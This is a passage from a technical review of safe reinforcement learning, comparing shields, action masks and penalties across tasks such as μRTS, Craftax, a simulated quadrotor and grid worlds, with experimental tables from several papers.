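### Looking ahead in a learned model

An agent without an emulator can learn to predict its environment. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) applies this idea in a method called latent shielding. The method builds on Dreamer, a learning algorithm that compresses its observations into a short internal description and predicts how that description will change after each action. Latent shielding adds a network that predicts whether a future state breaks the safety rule.

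Before each action, the program simulates up to 20 futures in the learned model. If the share of futures with a violation exceeds a threshold, it tries other actions until one passes, and picks at random if none does. Even if the model were perfect, sampling error would let some risky actions through. With 20 futures and a threshold of 15%, an action with a true risk of 30% would pass about 11% of the time.

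A shield that relies on an untrained network can also obstruct learning. If the network starts by marking every state as unsafe, the agent can't explore enough to correct it. To avoid this, He and colleagues left the shield off until the network's predictions had improved. They also replaced the reward with a penalty whenever the shield intervened or a safety violation occurred, so the agent learned from both.

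They compared the method with unshielded Dreamer, with the emulator-based shield and with the constrained algorithm CPO. One task was to reach targets on a grid while avoiding unsafe cells, and the other was to drive up to a cliff edge without going over. Each table entry gives the total number of violations in training, followed by the average number per test episode.

| Task | Latent shield | No shield | Emulator shield | CPO |
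|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid | 1,262; 0.30 | 2,306; 2.25 | 0; 0 | 16,455; 13.43 |
| Randomly generated grids | 14,018; 4.50 | 15,309; 33.7 | 0; 0 | 18,705; 19.60 |
| Cliff, controls stick 10% of the time | 58; 0 | 90; 0 | 24; 0 | 973; 3.40 |
| Cliff, controls stick 50% of the time | 92; 0.18 | 158; 0.54 | 80; 0.22 | 3,126; 0.48 |

CPO's training totals look worse partly because it trained for two to five times as long. The unshielded agent also had a penalty for violations, so the latent shield's improvement on the random grids, from 34 violations per test episode to 4.5, is relative to using a penalty alone. But the shield reduced training violations there by only 8%. The agent has to enter unsafe states to learn what they look like, so this kind of shield offers little protection early in training, when the agent makes many of its mistakes.

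In tests on the cliff with the least reliable controls, the latent shield did about as well as the emulator shield, which checked 1,024 futures at every step. The results varied too much between runs to rank the two. The latent shield loses the formal guarantee, as He and colleagues acknowledge, because its safety depends on how accurately the agent has learned the environment.

*Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) applies the idea to Atari games and changes three parts of it. The model predicts the cost of a state instead of labelling it safe or unsafe. A separate policy, trained to keep costs low, takes over when the shield intervenes. Additional networks estimate the costs beyond the simulated steps, which extends the look-ahead without longer simulations. The cost critic in ProSh similarly estimates future costs, but without any simulation.

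### When the agent can't see its exact position

So far, the shield has had access to the state of the game, or at least to a prediction of it. With partial observation, several states can look the same. A robot's sensors in a dark building may only narrow its location to three rooms. If turning right is dangerous in one of them, the shield has to block that turn in all three.

The shield therefore has to track sets of possible states, which far outnumber the states themselves. A grid of 64 cells has 2⁶⁴ − 1 non-empty sets, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides such an environment into parts and computes a smaller shield for each. A quarter of the grid has 16 cells and only 65,535 non-empty sets. This count leaves out the extra cells at its borders, which each shield needs to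 account for the agent crossing into the next part.

The method requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. Carr and colleagues report that it works in environments a hundred times larger than earlier model-based methods could handle. The gain depends on a good way to divide the problem. Besides splitting an area into smaller ones, they suggest tracking fuel separately from avoiding collisions.

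### Several agents at once

With several learning agents, the shield has to check combinations of actions. Ten robots with five moves each have almost 10 million combinations of moves at every step, and on a board of 100 cells they have 10²⁰ combinations of positions. Giving each area its own shield avoids this growth, but a shield with no information about the next area can't determine whether entering it is safe, so it blocks robots at the border even when the way is clear.

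Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, start each agent with its own shield, which looks a few steps ahead. When agents come close to each other, their shields merge and use the positions of the whole group, then split again when the agents move apart. The agents also receive a penalty for each action that a shield replaces. The saving in computation disappears if all the agents gather in one place, because their shields then merge into a single central one.

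## Masking or penalising invalid actions in a strategy game

Most of the commands an agent can issue in a strategy game are impossible to carry out, such as an order to a unit that does not exist. They are harmless, unlike the dangerous moves the shield had to identify in Pac-Man and the Atari games, but the game discards them and the agent wastes a step. In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) compared the two usual remedies, which are masking invalid commands and penalising the agent for issuing them.

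### How a mask changes what the agent learns

A policy network gives each action a score *z*, which can be any number. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi(i)=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The softmax turns action scores of 1, 1 and 2 into probabilities of about 0.21, 0.21 and 0.58. To mask the third action, the program replaces its score with a huge negative number, such as −100 million, before applying the softmax. The probabilities become 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

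The mask also affects learning. Policy-gradient algorithms, the family that includes PPO, make actions more likely if they turned out well. When action *i* leads to a total reward of *G*, the basic algorithm changes each score *z_j* in proportion to

$$G\,\big(\mathbf{1}[i=j]-\pi(j)\big),$$

where the bracket **1**[*i* = *j*] is 1 for the chosen action and 0 for the others. Suppose the agent takes the first action and *G* is 1:

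| Method | Probabilities for choosing | Direction of change in the three scores |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 0.21, 0.21, 0.58 | +0.79, −0.21, −0.58 |
| Mask | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | +0.5, −0.5, 0 |
| Mask for choosing only ("naive") | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | +0.79, −0.21, −0.58 |

With a proper mask, a constant replaces the third score, so that score gets no gradient. Huang and Ontañón prove that this is the correct gradient for the masked policy. In any state, the mask either leaves a score alone or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable, so the standard theory still applies. The naive version samples actions from the masked probabilities but computes the gradient from the unmasked ones. It therefore adjusts the score of an action that the agent never tried, downwards after a positive total and upwards after a negative one.

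Suppose training with the proper mask continues until the first two scores are 3 and −1. The agent then takes the first action 98% of the time. The forbidden third action still has a score of 2, so the agent takes it 27% of the time if someone removes the mask. More training, to scores of 6 and −4, would reduce that to 1.8%, but only by raising the best action's score, without teaching the agent anything about the forbidden one.

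In a real network, a masked action's score can also change, because all scores come from shared weights and an update in one state moves the scores in others. If harvesting earns a reward next to a resource, training raises harvesting's score there, and probably also a few cells away, where the mask blocks it.

### The experiment

The game is μRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. The agent starts with a base and a worker, and earns 1 point each time the worker harvests a resource and 1 more when it brings the resource back. A game lasts up to 200 steps. Each command has eight parts, including the unit that acts, the type of action and the direction. On the largest map, these parts combine into about 3 billion possible commands. The base and the worker are usually the only valid choices of unit, whatever the size of the map.

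Huang and Ontañón trained PPO agents for 500,000 steps on four map sizes, with four random seeds each. The mask covered only the acting unit and the target of an attack, so masked agents could still give other kinds of invalid command. Unmasked agents received a reward of 0, −0.01, −0.1 or −1 for each invalid command. The tables below convert the reported percentages of training time into steps. A map counts as solved when the average over ten games passes 40 points.

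| Map | Chance that a random unit is valid | First reward, masked | First reward, penalised | Solved, masked | Solved, naive mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 12.5% | 350 | 2,550–3,000 | 43,000 | 59,000 |
| 10×10 | 2% | 250 | 7,850–17,150 | 56,000 | 70,000 |
| 16×16 | 0.8% | 400 | 2,000–2,200 | 57,000 | 153,000 |
| 24×24 | 0.35% | 350 | 7,000–9,600 | 92,000 | 246,000 |

The largest map has 36 times as many cells as the smallest, but the masked agents needed only about twice as long to solve it. The final scores, in points per game, differ even more:

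| Agent | 4×4 | 10×10 | 16×16 | 24×24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Naive mask | 59.6 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 38.5 |
| Mask removed after training | 33.5 | 25.9 | 17.3 | 17.4 |
| No mask, penalty 0 | 30.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| No mask, penalty −0.01 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| No mask, penalty −0.1 | 30.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| No mask, penalty −1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

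A small penalty worked as well as the mask on the smallest map, though the penalised agent took about 72,000 steps to solve it. No penalty worked on the three larger maps.

The agent trained with the naive mask got the highest score on the smallest map, where it learned to cross to the other side for more resources. On larger maps, it learned more slowly than the agent trained with the proper mask, and its policy changed far more from one update to the next. PPO tries to keep those changes small, so Huang and Ontañón warn that naive masking may do worse on harder tasks.

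### Why penalties did worse on larger maps

On the 24×24 map, an agent that chooses at random picks a valid unit about once in 288 steps, and about half of its games would contain no valid choice. To harvest a resource next to the worker, the agent must pick the worker, the right one of six action types and the right one of four directions. The chance of doing this at random is 1 in 13,824 without the mask and 1 in 48 with it. The agent can learn from a penalty that a command was bad, but not which other command would have earned a point.

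The penalised agents found a reward early in training and still failed, so finding the first reward was not the only obstacle. On the 10×10 and 16×16 maps, agents with a negative penalty chose an invalid unit at most once in 50 games on average, but they also earned at most 1 point per game. These results suggest that they learned to give commands that avoided the penalty but achieved almost nothing. Agents with a penalty of 0 had no incentive to avoid invalid commands, and on the three larger maps they chose an invalid unit on more than 90% of steps.

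The size of the penalty matters too. With a penalty of −1, an agent giving random commands on the largest map loses about 199 points per game, far more than it gains from an occasional harvest. This penalty gave the worst results overall, and Huang and Ontañón conclude that it discouraged exploration.

Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, identify a further cause, which operates even without a penalty. Their main example is Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, in which "descend" works only on a staircase. Everywhere else it wastes a step, so training lowers its score. Because of the shared weights, the score also falls at the staircase, before the agent has ever reached it. For an action *a* and a state *s** that the agent has not yet visited, they prove that

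$$\pi_T(a\mid s^*)\;\le\;\frac{e^{-K_T}}{n},$$

where *n* is the number of actions and *K_T* is the total fall in the score over *T* updates. With 43 actions, the probability starts at 2.3%, and a fall of 5.4 brings it down to about 0.01%.

In the Craftax experiment, the probability of descending at a staircase without a mask fell below 0.01% within 50 million steps and stayed below 1% for more than 100 million. With a mask, it stayed above 10%. Craftax does not penalise invalid actions. An invalid action's score falls in proportion to how much worse the action is than the policy's average, so a penalty should speed up the suppression.

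A common way to keep an agent exploring is to give it a bonus for spreading probability across its actions. The theorem guarantees that this bonus keeps the probability above some floor, but the floor can be too low to matter in practice. With the simplest agent's settings and a maximum reward of only 1, the floor is *e* to the power of −10,000. The proof assumes that the scores are linear in fixed features of the state. Deep networks also learn the features, so the evidence for them comes from experiments.

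The unmasked Craftax agents had mostly recovered after a billion steps. The largest network scored 43.9 without a mask and 45.6 with one, and the simplest scored 26.9 and 30.4. Between 12% and 19% of Craftax actions are valid in a typical state, compared with 0.35% of the unit choices on the largest μRTS map. Penalties therefore probably failed completely in μRTS largely because so few commands were valid and training was shorter.

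### Removing the mask after training

Huang and Ontañón also tested the masked agents with the mask removed. These agents kept 84% of their score on the smallest map and 43% on the two largest. They still did far better than the penalised agents on every map except the smallest, where they scored 33.5 and the agent with a penalty of −0.01 scored 40.

The unmasked agents reached those scores even though they wasted most of their steps on invalid actions. On the 24×24 map, they chose an invalid unit on about 151 of 200 steps. The penalised agents were much better at avoiding invalid units but much worse at the task.

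Zabounidis and colleagues found that early in training, their masked agent gave "descend" a pre-mask probability of 30% to 50% in states where it was invalid. An untrained network gives it 2.3%. Training had made the blocked action much more likely before masking, presumably because descending is useful at staircases and little in training pushed the network to distinguish valid states from invalid ones. The network's internal features for the two kinds of state had a correlation of about 0.8.

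They also report that masked agents drop to a score of −0.9 without the true mask. The test replaced that mask with predictions from a part of the network that had never learned to predict validity, and such predictions can block the right actions as well as allow the wrong ones. The score therefore gives little evidence of how the agents would perform with no mask at all.

The proposed remedy is to train the network, while the true mask is still in place, to predict which actions are valid. The predictions were 99% accurate. The largest Craftax agent scored 43.2 using them and 48.8 using the true mask. That accuracy may be enough for a game, but with 43 actions it still means about 0.4 wrong predictions per step on average.

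Lassoued, Lier and Schwung (2026) address the same dependence in factory scheduling in *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling*. They use an ordinary mask for outside events such as machine breakdowns. For the fixed rules of the schedule, they study an alternative that gives invalid actions a negative gradient, so the network learns to avoid them.

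Someone can also remove a mask by accident. The documentation of Stable-Baselines3 Contrib, a library with a masked version of PPO, warns users to use special evaluation functions that apply the mask instead of the standard ones. A test without the mask measures a different policy from the one that will run.

### Masks for continuous actions

A mask over a list of actions can't handle continuous controls such as a steering angle or a motor's thrust. The squeezing method of Krasowski and colleagues, which turned a steering angle of +24 degrees into +8, works when each control has its own safe range, which is often not the case. In a quadrotor, the sum of the thrusts controls the climb and their differences control the tilt, so the safe thrust of one rotor depends on the others. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) presents three masks for convex sets, which have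 no dents or holes.

Suppose two controls each run from −1 to 1, and an action is safe if their absolute values add up to at most 1. The safe actions then form a diamond inside the square of all possible actions.

- The ray mask shrinks each action towards the centre. The proposal (0.8, 0.8) lies 80% of the way from the centre to the edge of the square, so the mask moves it 80% of the way to the edge of the diamond, to (0.4, 0.4).
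- The generator mask describes the safe set as a sum of line segments, and the policy chooses a position on each segment. Here the segments run along the directions (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). Positions of 0.8 and 0.2 give the action (0.5, 0.3).
- The distributional mask sets the probability of every action outside the diamond to zero and scales up the rest, as a mask over a list does.

The researchers tested the masks with PPO on four simulated tasks. In the first three, the permitted actions were the safe ones. In the fourth, a walking robot had to stay within a power limit. The table gives average scores over ten trained agents:

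| Task | Share of actions permitted | No mask | Random replacement | Ray | Generator | Distributional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal around an obstacle | 70% | −71 | −60 | −20 | 19 | −14 |
| Quadrotor in 2D | 28% | −0.80 | −0.25 | −0.26 | −0.25 | −0.23 |
| Quadrotor in 3D | 25% | −1.00 | −0.68 | −0.63 | −0.68 | −0.66 |
| Walking robot | 8% | 1 | 235 | 1,942 | 1,444 | Too slow to test |

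On the first task, the unmasked agent lost 100 points for a collision, so that result compares masking with a penalty. On the quadrotors, replacing bad actions at random worked about as well as masking. The unmasked walking robot failed because every violation ended the episode. Without the power limit, the robot scored slightly higher than with the ray mask, but it almost always exceeded the limit.

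For the walking robot, training took 1.6 times as long with the generator mask and 2.7 times as long with the ray mask. It would have taken about 170 times as long with the distributional mask, which draws each action by a long random walk through the permitted set.

The distributional mask also had a flaw like that of naive masking. Its update ignored how the mask rescales the probabilities, because the exact gradient was too hard to compute. A follow-up paper, *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions* (Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff, 2025), compared this shortcut with more accurate calculations. Agents that used the shortcut mostly failed to learn, with one exception on a quadrotor. The more accurate versions generally learned the tasks, and a faster sampling method reduced the computing time.

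Removing a ray mask makes forbidden actions available and also changes the effect of the policy's outputs. A policy trained with the steering mask has learned to output +24 to steer at +8 degrees. Without the mask, the vehicle steers at +24 degrees, well outside the safe range of −10 to +10. Removing a generator mask may make the output unusable, since the walking robot's policy, for example, produced 36 numbers for six controls.

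*CAMEL* (2025) reduces the agent's dependence on the mask by applying a continuous mask only some of the time, so that the agent learns to act with and without it. The mask is based on a language model's suggestions and may exclude good actions. Applying a safety mask only some of the time would permit violations during training.

### From invalid actions to unsafe ones

An invalid action usually wastes a step, whereas an unsafe one can cause damage. On the largest map, the penalised agents took at least 7,000 steps to find their first reward, and at first nearly all their commands were invalid. A robot could not learn by colliding thousands of times, so the case for external enforcement is stronger in safety than in the game.

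The case against penalties is weaker. They failed in μRTS when more than 95% of the choices were invalid, but if only 5% of actions are unsafe, the agent can explore almost freely. The delivery drone with a collision penalty eventually learned to avoid the second drone.

Unlike invalid actions, unsafe ones can increase an agent's reward. The suppression theorem requires that a blocked action be worse than the best valid one. The delivery robot's shortcut doesn't meet that condition when the collision penalty is below 25, so an unmasked agent would learn to take the shortcut more often. If the penalty is high enough, the theorem's warning applies in a different way, since a drone that loses points for descending near buildings may also become reluctant to descend at its landing pad.

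The game's mask is easy to compute because the program only has to look up which units exist. Computing a safety mask requires predicting where an action will lead, as with the car that speeds towards a cliff. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) describes a mask of this kind. Stolz and colleagues say that obtaining the set of permitted actions can be a major challenge, particularly when the set differs from state to state.

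Errors in the mask also matter more for a robot. The μRTS mask covered two of a command's eight parts, and the agents still solved every map because the game discarded any invalid commands the mask missed. A robot has no such second check unless its designers add one.

The result of the removal test is the hardest to apply to safety problems. After an invalid command, the agent can try again from nearly the same position, so it still has time to score even if it wastes 151 of 200 steps. In the example with scores of 3, −1 and 2, a game-playing agent wastes about a quarter of its steps once the mask is removed. If the forbidden action were a collision, the agent would have a 95% chance of at least one collision within ten steps.

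## Shielded and penalised agents compared on a quadrotor and in newer tests

The strategy-game experiments tested masks and penalties on harmless commands. Krasowski and colleagues studied unsafe actions, in what they describe as the first comparison of replacement, projection and masking on the same tasks (released in 2022, final version 2023). All three methods use the same safe set, so differences between them come from how each corrects an action.

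### One safe set, three ways to enforce it

The first task is to balance a pendulum upright. The second, which shows a clearer difference between the methods, is to keep a simulated quadrotor hovering at a fixed point despite random disturbances. The quadrotor moves only in a vertical plane. Its state consists of six numbers (position, velocity, tilt and rate of tilt), and the agent sets the thrust and the tilt command.

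The researchers computed the safe set in advance, allowing for any disturbance within stated limits. At run time, the program accepts an action only if every state it could lead to lies in that set.

The comparison covered five algorithm variants, with ten random seeds each: TD3, SAC, DQN, PPO with continuous actions, and PPO with discrete actions. Each variant was trained both with and without protection. No protected agent violated the safety rule, but the unprotected agents violated it during training and continued to do so after learning had converged.

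The table gives averages over 30 quadrotor flights after training, with the protection still on and the naive learning record. Scores closer to zero are better, and the percentages are intervention rates.

| Algorithm | Unprotected: violation rate | Unprotected: score | Random replacement | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | 0.94 | −0.86 | −0.39 (23%) | −0.31 (47%) |
| PPO, list of actions | 0 | −0.11 | −0.13 (2%) | −0.34 (46%) |
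| TD3 | 0.95 | −0.90 | −0.19 (12%) | −0.25 (26%) |
| SAC | 0.96 | −0.88 | −0.15 (5%) | −0.20 (52%) |

Replacement had the best average score, but it wasn't the best method for every algorithm. Continuous PPO did better with projection, and TD3 did best with masking, at −0.16. With DQN, replacement and projection both scored between −0.05 and −0.09.

The unprotected agents receive no penalty for leaving the safe set. Their reward depends on how close the quadrotor stays to its target and slightly on the controls. The experiment therefore compares external enforcement with no safety training, rather than with a learned penalty. The task also favours enforcement, because keeping the quadrotor in a region around its hover point helps it hover. Krasowski and colleagues point out that safety and performance often conflict, as when a car arrives sooner by driving faster.

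### Why projection to the edge caused trouble

If the quadrotor is drifting left and the policy proposes tilting it further left, projection allows as much of that tilt as the safe set permits, so the quadrotor can end up right at the edge of the set. Fewer actions are safe there, so the next proposal is more likely to be unsafe too. After a few unsafe proposals in a row, very few safe actions remain. Random replacement usually leaves more safe actions available.

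The edge also causes numerical problems. A small rounding error can leave the optimization without a solution, so the program has to reuse an earlier one or switch to a fail-safe controller. Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless the designers already have a barrier function or a predictive controller. They suggest that future versions aim for a point inside the edge by a learned margin.

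Masking did worse partly because the squeezing method used to implement it requires each control's safe range to be centred on the middle of its full range, which can exclude many safe actions. The later masks of Stolz and colleagues do not have this restriction.

Replacement can also require little computation, because a fail-safe controller needs to supply only one safe action, whereas a mask over a list has to check every action on it. With a penalty for each intervention, fail-safe replacement scored between −0.17 and −0.31 for the four algorithms in the table, close to random replacement with the same penalty.

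### What the learning record changed

The choice of learning record made a large difference to PPO and very little to TD3 and SAC. These are the quadrotor results with random replacement:

| Learning record | PPO, continuous | PPO, list | TD3 | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen action (naive) | −0.39 (23%) | −0.13 (2%) | −0.19 (12%) | −0.15 (5%) |
| Chosen action with a penalty (adaption penalty) | −0.28 (10%) | −0.11 (0%) | −0.21 (13%) | −0.15 (5%) |
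| Executed action (safe action) | −0.43 (86%) | −0.42 (82%) | −0.18 (7%) | −0.15 (5%) |
| Both | −0.36 (41%) | −0.38 (32%) | −0.21 (6%) | −0.16 (5%) |

PPO is on-policy, so substituted actions do not suit it as training data. The record of executed actions also omits the unsafe proposals, so it provides no direct training signal against them. After training with that record, PPO still proposed unsafe actions on more than 80% of steps. TD3 and SAC are off-policy, and the substituted actions caused few problems in training them.

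The reward formulas show why a penalty can help. With the naive record and random replacement, every unsafe proposal in a given state has the same expected immediate reward, the average over the safe actions. If three safe actions have rewards of 1, 2 and 3, an unsafe proposal has an expected reward of 2, so an agent that has found the action with reward 3 already has a reason to prefer it. Under projection, an unsafe proposal gets the reward of the nearest safe action. If that is the best safe action, the agent gets the same reward for proposing it as for proposing something far outside the safe set. Deducting even a small amount for each correction makes the safe proposal better.

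The results fit this explanation. For PPO with a list of actions and projection, the penalty cut the intervention rate from 46% to 2% and raised the score from −0.34 to −0.24. The penalised record gave the highest average reward and the lowest average intervention rate across all five algorithms, for both replacement and projection. Krasowski and colleagues recommend using this record where possible. A constant penalty was enough in their tests, but they warn that other tasks may need careful tuning and that an agent may learn to exploit a poorly designed reward.

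All of this evidence comes from two small simulated tasks and a correct model. The quadrotor simulation draws its disturbances only from the range that the safe set allows for. Krasowski and colleagues argue that the findings are likely to transfer, because engineers can often describe a complex machine with a simpler model and a larger disturbance. But their method of checking actions takes too much computation for systems with many more variables. They also say that stronger claims about the best method need further research, and that few studies cover complex systems or real-world applications.

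### When the shield has to learn the probabilities

Designers often know what can happen in an environment but not how likely it is. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* covers this case with a shield that starts from a list of possible transitions and estimates their probabilities from the agent's experience. The estimates are updated and the shield is recomputed every 1,000 episodes. By default, the shield uses the worst value in each estimated range, looks 100 steps ahead and permits a risk of 5%. If no action meets that limit, the shield allows the safest action and any others within one percentage point of it.

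At first almost every action looks too risky, so the shield mostly uses this fallback. The agent's exploratory steps deliberately ignore the shield. When the researchers confined exploration to permitted actions, the agent missed better routes in two of the five environments because the shield kept blocking areas it had little data on.

The comparison includes an unshielded agent that is penalised for violations and an agent whose shield uses the true probabilities. All the agents use Q-learning, and the researchers ran each configuration 100 times. In most environments, the agent with the learned shield committed about as many violations during training as the agent whose shield used the true probabilities. The penalised agent was generally less safe.

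The differences are largest in an environment called gravity, where the agent collects rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well that can pull it in. Later checkpoints are riskier, and the agent can leave early through an exit.

| Agent | Information given in advance | Final reward | Chance of an unsafe episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, no shield | None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Learned shield, 6 steps ahead | Possible transitions | 24.61 | 47.1% |
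| Learned shield, 100 steps ahead | Possible transitions | 8.27 | 4% |
| Learned shield, 200 steps ahead | Possible transitions | 1.24 | 1.5% |
| True-model shield | Possible transitions and their probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |

The true-model shield and the learned shield with a look-ahead of 100 steps were about equally safe, but the agent with the true-model shield earned more than twice as much reward. The difference shows how much reward the other agent lost on this task because its shield lacked the true probabilities. Updating the learned shield less often recovered some of the reward. With an update every 2,000 episodes, the agent earned 12.92, but 8.2% of its episodes were unsafe.

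The penalised agent almost always ended up in the well, despite what the researchers call a strong penalty. They explain that frequent positive rewards outweighed the penalty in the learning algorithm. The same thing happened in crossroads, an environment where the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a 40.1% chance of a violation. The penalised agent took the risky road and earned a reward of 9.57, while the agent with the default learned shield took the safe one and earned 5.12.

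The risk in Crossroads is deferred by design, which may put the penalised agent at a disadvantage. The agent discounts rewards and penalties by a factor of 0.9 per step, so a penalty 75 steps away counts for only about 0.04% of its full size. The shield doesn't discount future violations, but it has a similar weakness if its horizon is too short. Agents whose shields had a horizon of 75 steps or fewer also took the risky road.

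A learned shield can also make a policy less safe. In a simulation of two aircraft on crossing paths, the agent with the default shield had an 8.3% chance of an unsafe episode, above the shield's 5% limit for a single decision. The agent had found an imperfect route early and gathered a lot of data about it. Routes with less data had wider uncertainty ranges, so the shield rated them more dangerous and kept the agent on the first route. Shields that used the best value in each range allowed more exploration in this simulation.

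### Full knowledge against a small penalty

The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* translates each grid world into a complete model for the shields, including all the probabilities. The comparison agent uses ordinary PPO and has to learn about the dangers from penalties. The results are averages over five runs.

On the slippery ground beside lava, the agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for slipping into the lava. With a shield that limited risk to either 1% or 0.1%, the agent earned high rewards early in training and had only a few violations. The unshielded agent also learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training.

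The size of the penalty may explain part of this result. If the agent discounts rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, a ten-step detour reduces the value of the goal from 1 to about 0.90. A direct route with a 5% risk of lava is worth about the same, since 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.90. If the detour is any longer, the risky route is better. As with the delivery robot's shortcut, some of the violations could be part of the best policy under the stated rewards. PPO also keeps trying random actions during training, and some of these cause accidents near lava.

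In the grid world with a patrolling opponent, the agent earns 1 for reaching the goal, loses 1 if the opponent catches it, and loses 0.01 for every step. The shield permits no risk and treats the patrol as a safety game. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided capture. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent, and its reward stayed low. Penalties do not always fail, since the delivery drone in the earlier experiment eventually learned from them to avoid a hostile drone.

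### Learning which actions are recoverable

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, present a shield with three modes that require different amounts of prior knowledge. The exact mode starts with all the transition probabilities, the model-based mode estimates them, and the model-free mode learns the risk of each action directly. In every mode, the designers supply the safety rule as an automaton, as they did for the water tank.

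The program trains a task policy to pursue reward and a backup policy solely to avoid violations. When the task policy proposes an action, the shield estimates the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action and then follows the backup policy. If this risk is too high, the agent takes the backup policy's action instead.

Limiting the risk of each step does not by itself limit the total risk, as the drone examples showed. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore use step limits that add up to no more than the total permitted risk. For a total of 5% over 100 steps, an equal split allows 0.05% per step, which they consider overly cautious. In practice, they subtract each action's immediate risk from the permitted total and carry the remainder forward.

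Their learning record differs from the four that Krasowski and colleagues tested. When the shield rejects an action, the task policy stores a value of zero for it. The method requires all rewards to be zero or more, so no safe action can be worth less than a rejected one. The executed action is recorded separately with the reward it earned. Recovery RL, an older method, credits the result of a correction to the rejected action, as the naive record does. Goodall and Belardinelli warn that this can leave the agent proposing unsafe actions.

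The guarantees differ between the modes. The exact mode keeps the total risk within its limit from the first episode. In the model-based mode, the guarantee begins only after the agent has tried every action in every state a minimum number of times. This number grows in proportion to

$$\left(\frac{H}{\epsilon'}\right)^2 |S|,$$

apart from a logarithmic factor, where *H* is the number of steps the shield looks ahead, ε′ is the permitted error in the risk estimate and |*S*| is the number of states. With 400 states, 20 steps and an error of 1%, the expression is already 1.6 billion. The guarantee therefore offers no practical protection early in training. The model-free mode is guaranteed to meet the limit only once its estimates have converged.

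Goodall and Belardinelli compared two modes of the method with seven other methods, including Recovery RL, a penalty method with a fixed weight and three constrained algorithms. They used grid worlds and small control tasks with ten random seeds each, and measured the results over the last 100 training episodes. Their method met the required safety level in almost every environment, and most of its shortfalls were in the larger ones. The other methods were less consistent, and those that met the required level often earned less reward. These results don't show how many violations each agent committed earlier in training.

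A separate test compared the exact mode with ProbShield, the 2025 method in which the agent divides its risk budget among the possible next states. Both had complete information about the environment.

| Task | Required safety | RECREG: reward | RECREG: safety | ProbShield: reward | ProbShield: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 96% | −21.4 | 95.1% | −26.0 | 99.0% |
| Bridge crossing | 95% | 1.00 | 100% | 0.93 | 97.8% |
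| Grid with coloured bombs | 99% | 26.3 | 99.7% | 19.0 | 98.5% |
| Small Pac-Man | 99% | 0.995 | 99.7% | 0.966 | 99.3% |

Each method fell slightly short on one task, though within the measurement error. RECREG earned more reward than ProbShield on all four tasks, even though ProbShield has the stronger theoretical guarantee, that its restrictions preserve the best policy under the total risk limit. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the difference to ProbShield's larger action space. The agent has to choose a risk budget for every possible next state as well as an action, which makes the best policy harder to find.

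They also tested a deep-learning version on the submarine game Seaquest, using a learned model of the game instead of exact probabilities. It earned more reward than either an earlier learned shield or an algorithm with a self-adjusting penalty, and its violation rate was low. An agent with no safety training also had few violations of one of the two safety rules, which required the submarine to surface only with a diver on board, watch its oxygen and avoid enemies. Playing the game well requires roughly the same behaviour.

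### Are these comparisons fair?

In the lava and patrol experiments, the shield had the full model and the penalised agent did not. The results show that a complete description of the dangers is useful, but they are weaker evidence on whether shields or penalties make better use of the same knowledge. A designer with a full model could also use it to improve the penalty, for example by lowering the reward as soon as the agent takes an action that exceeds the risk limit, instead of only when it falls into the lava. None of these tests included an agent penalised this way.

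Whether this makes the comparison unfair depends on its purpose. Engineers who already have a reliable model need to know what they would gain by using it, so it makes sense to give the model to the shield. For someone without a model, the comparison leaves out the work of building one, which penalties and constrained algorithms don't require.

The learned shields come closer to a fair test. In the gravity environment, the shield and the penalised agent both had to learn the probabilities, although the shield also started with the list of possible transitions. With the default look-ahead, the shield reduced unsafe episodes from 99.2% to 4%, but also greatly reduced reward. RECREG's model-free mode starts with even less information, only the safety rule, and learns the rest from experience.

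The choice of penalty is another source of bias, because the gravity results cover ten look-ahead settings for the shield but only one penalty setting. A fairer test would vary both settings and compare the rewards at equal levels of safety. It would also count violations during tuning, because an engineer who tries ten penalties on a real machine may cause ten sets of accidents.

The final scores also measure different things, because a penalised agent acts alone during the test, while a shielded agent usually keeps its shield. Continuous PPO with the executed-action record never violated the quadrotor's safety rule, but the safety mechanism replaced 86% of its actions. The absence of violations is evidence that the mechanism works, and the high replacement rate suggests that the policy itself had learned little about safe flight.

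## Switching the shield off in the game of Snake

The quadrotor agents kept their protection on during the test flights. Alshiekh and colleagues advised in 2017 that a shield should stay on after training, because the final policy may still choose unsafe actions.

Könighofer and colleagues trained deep neural networks to play their two-player version of Snake, some with a shield and some without, and then had all of them play without one.

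### The Snake tests

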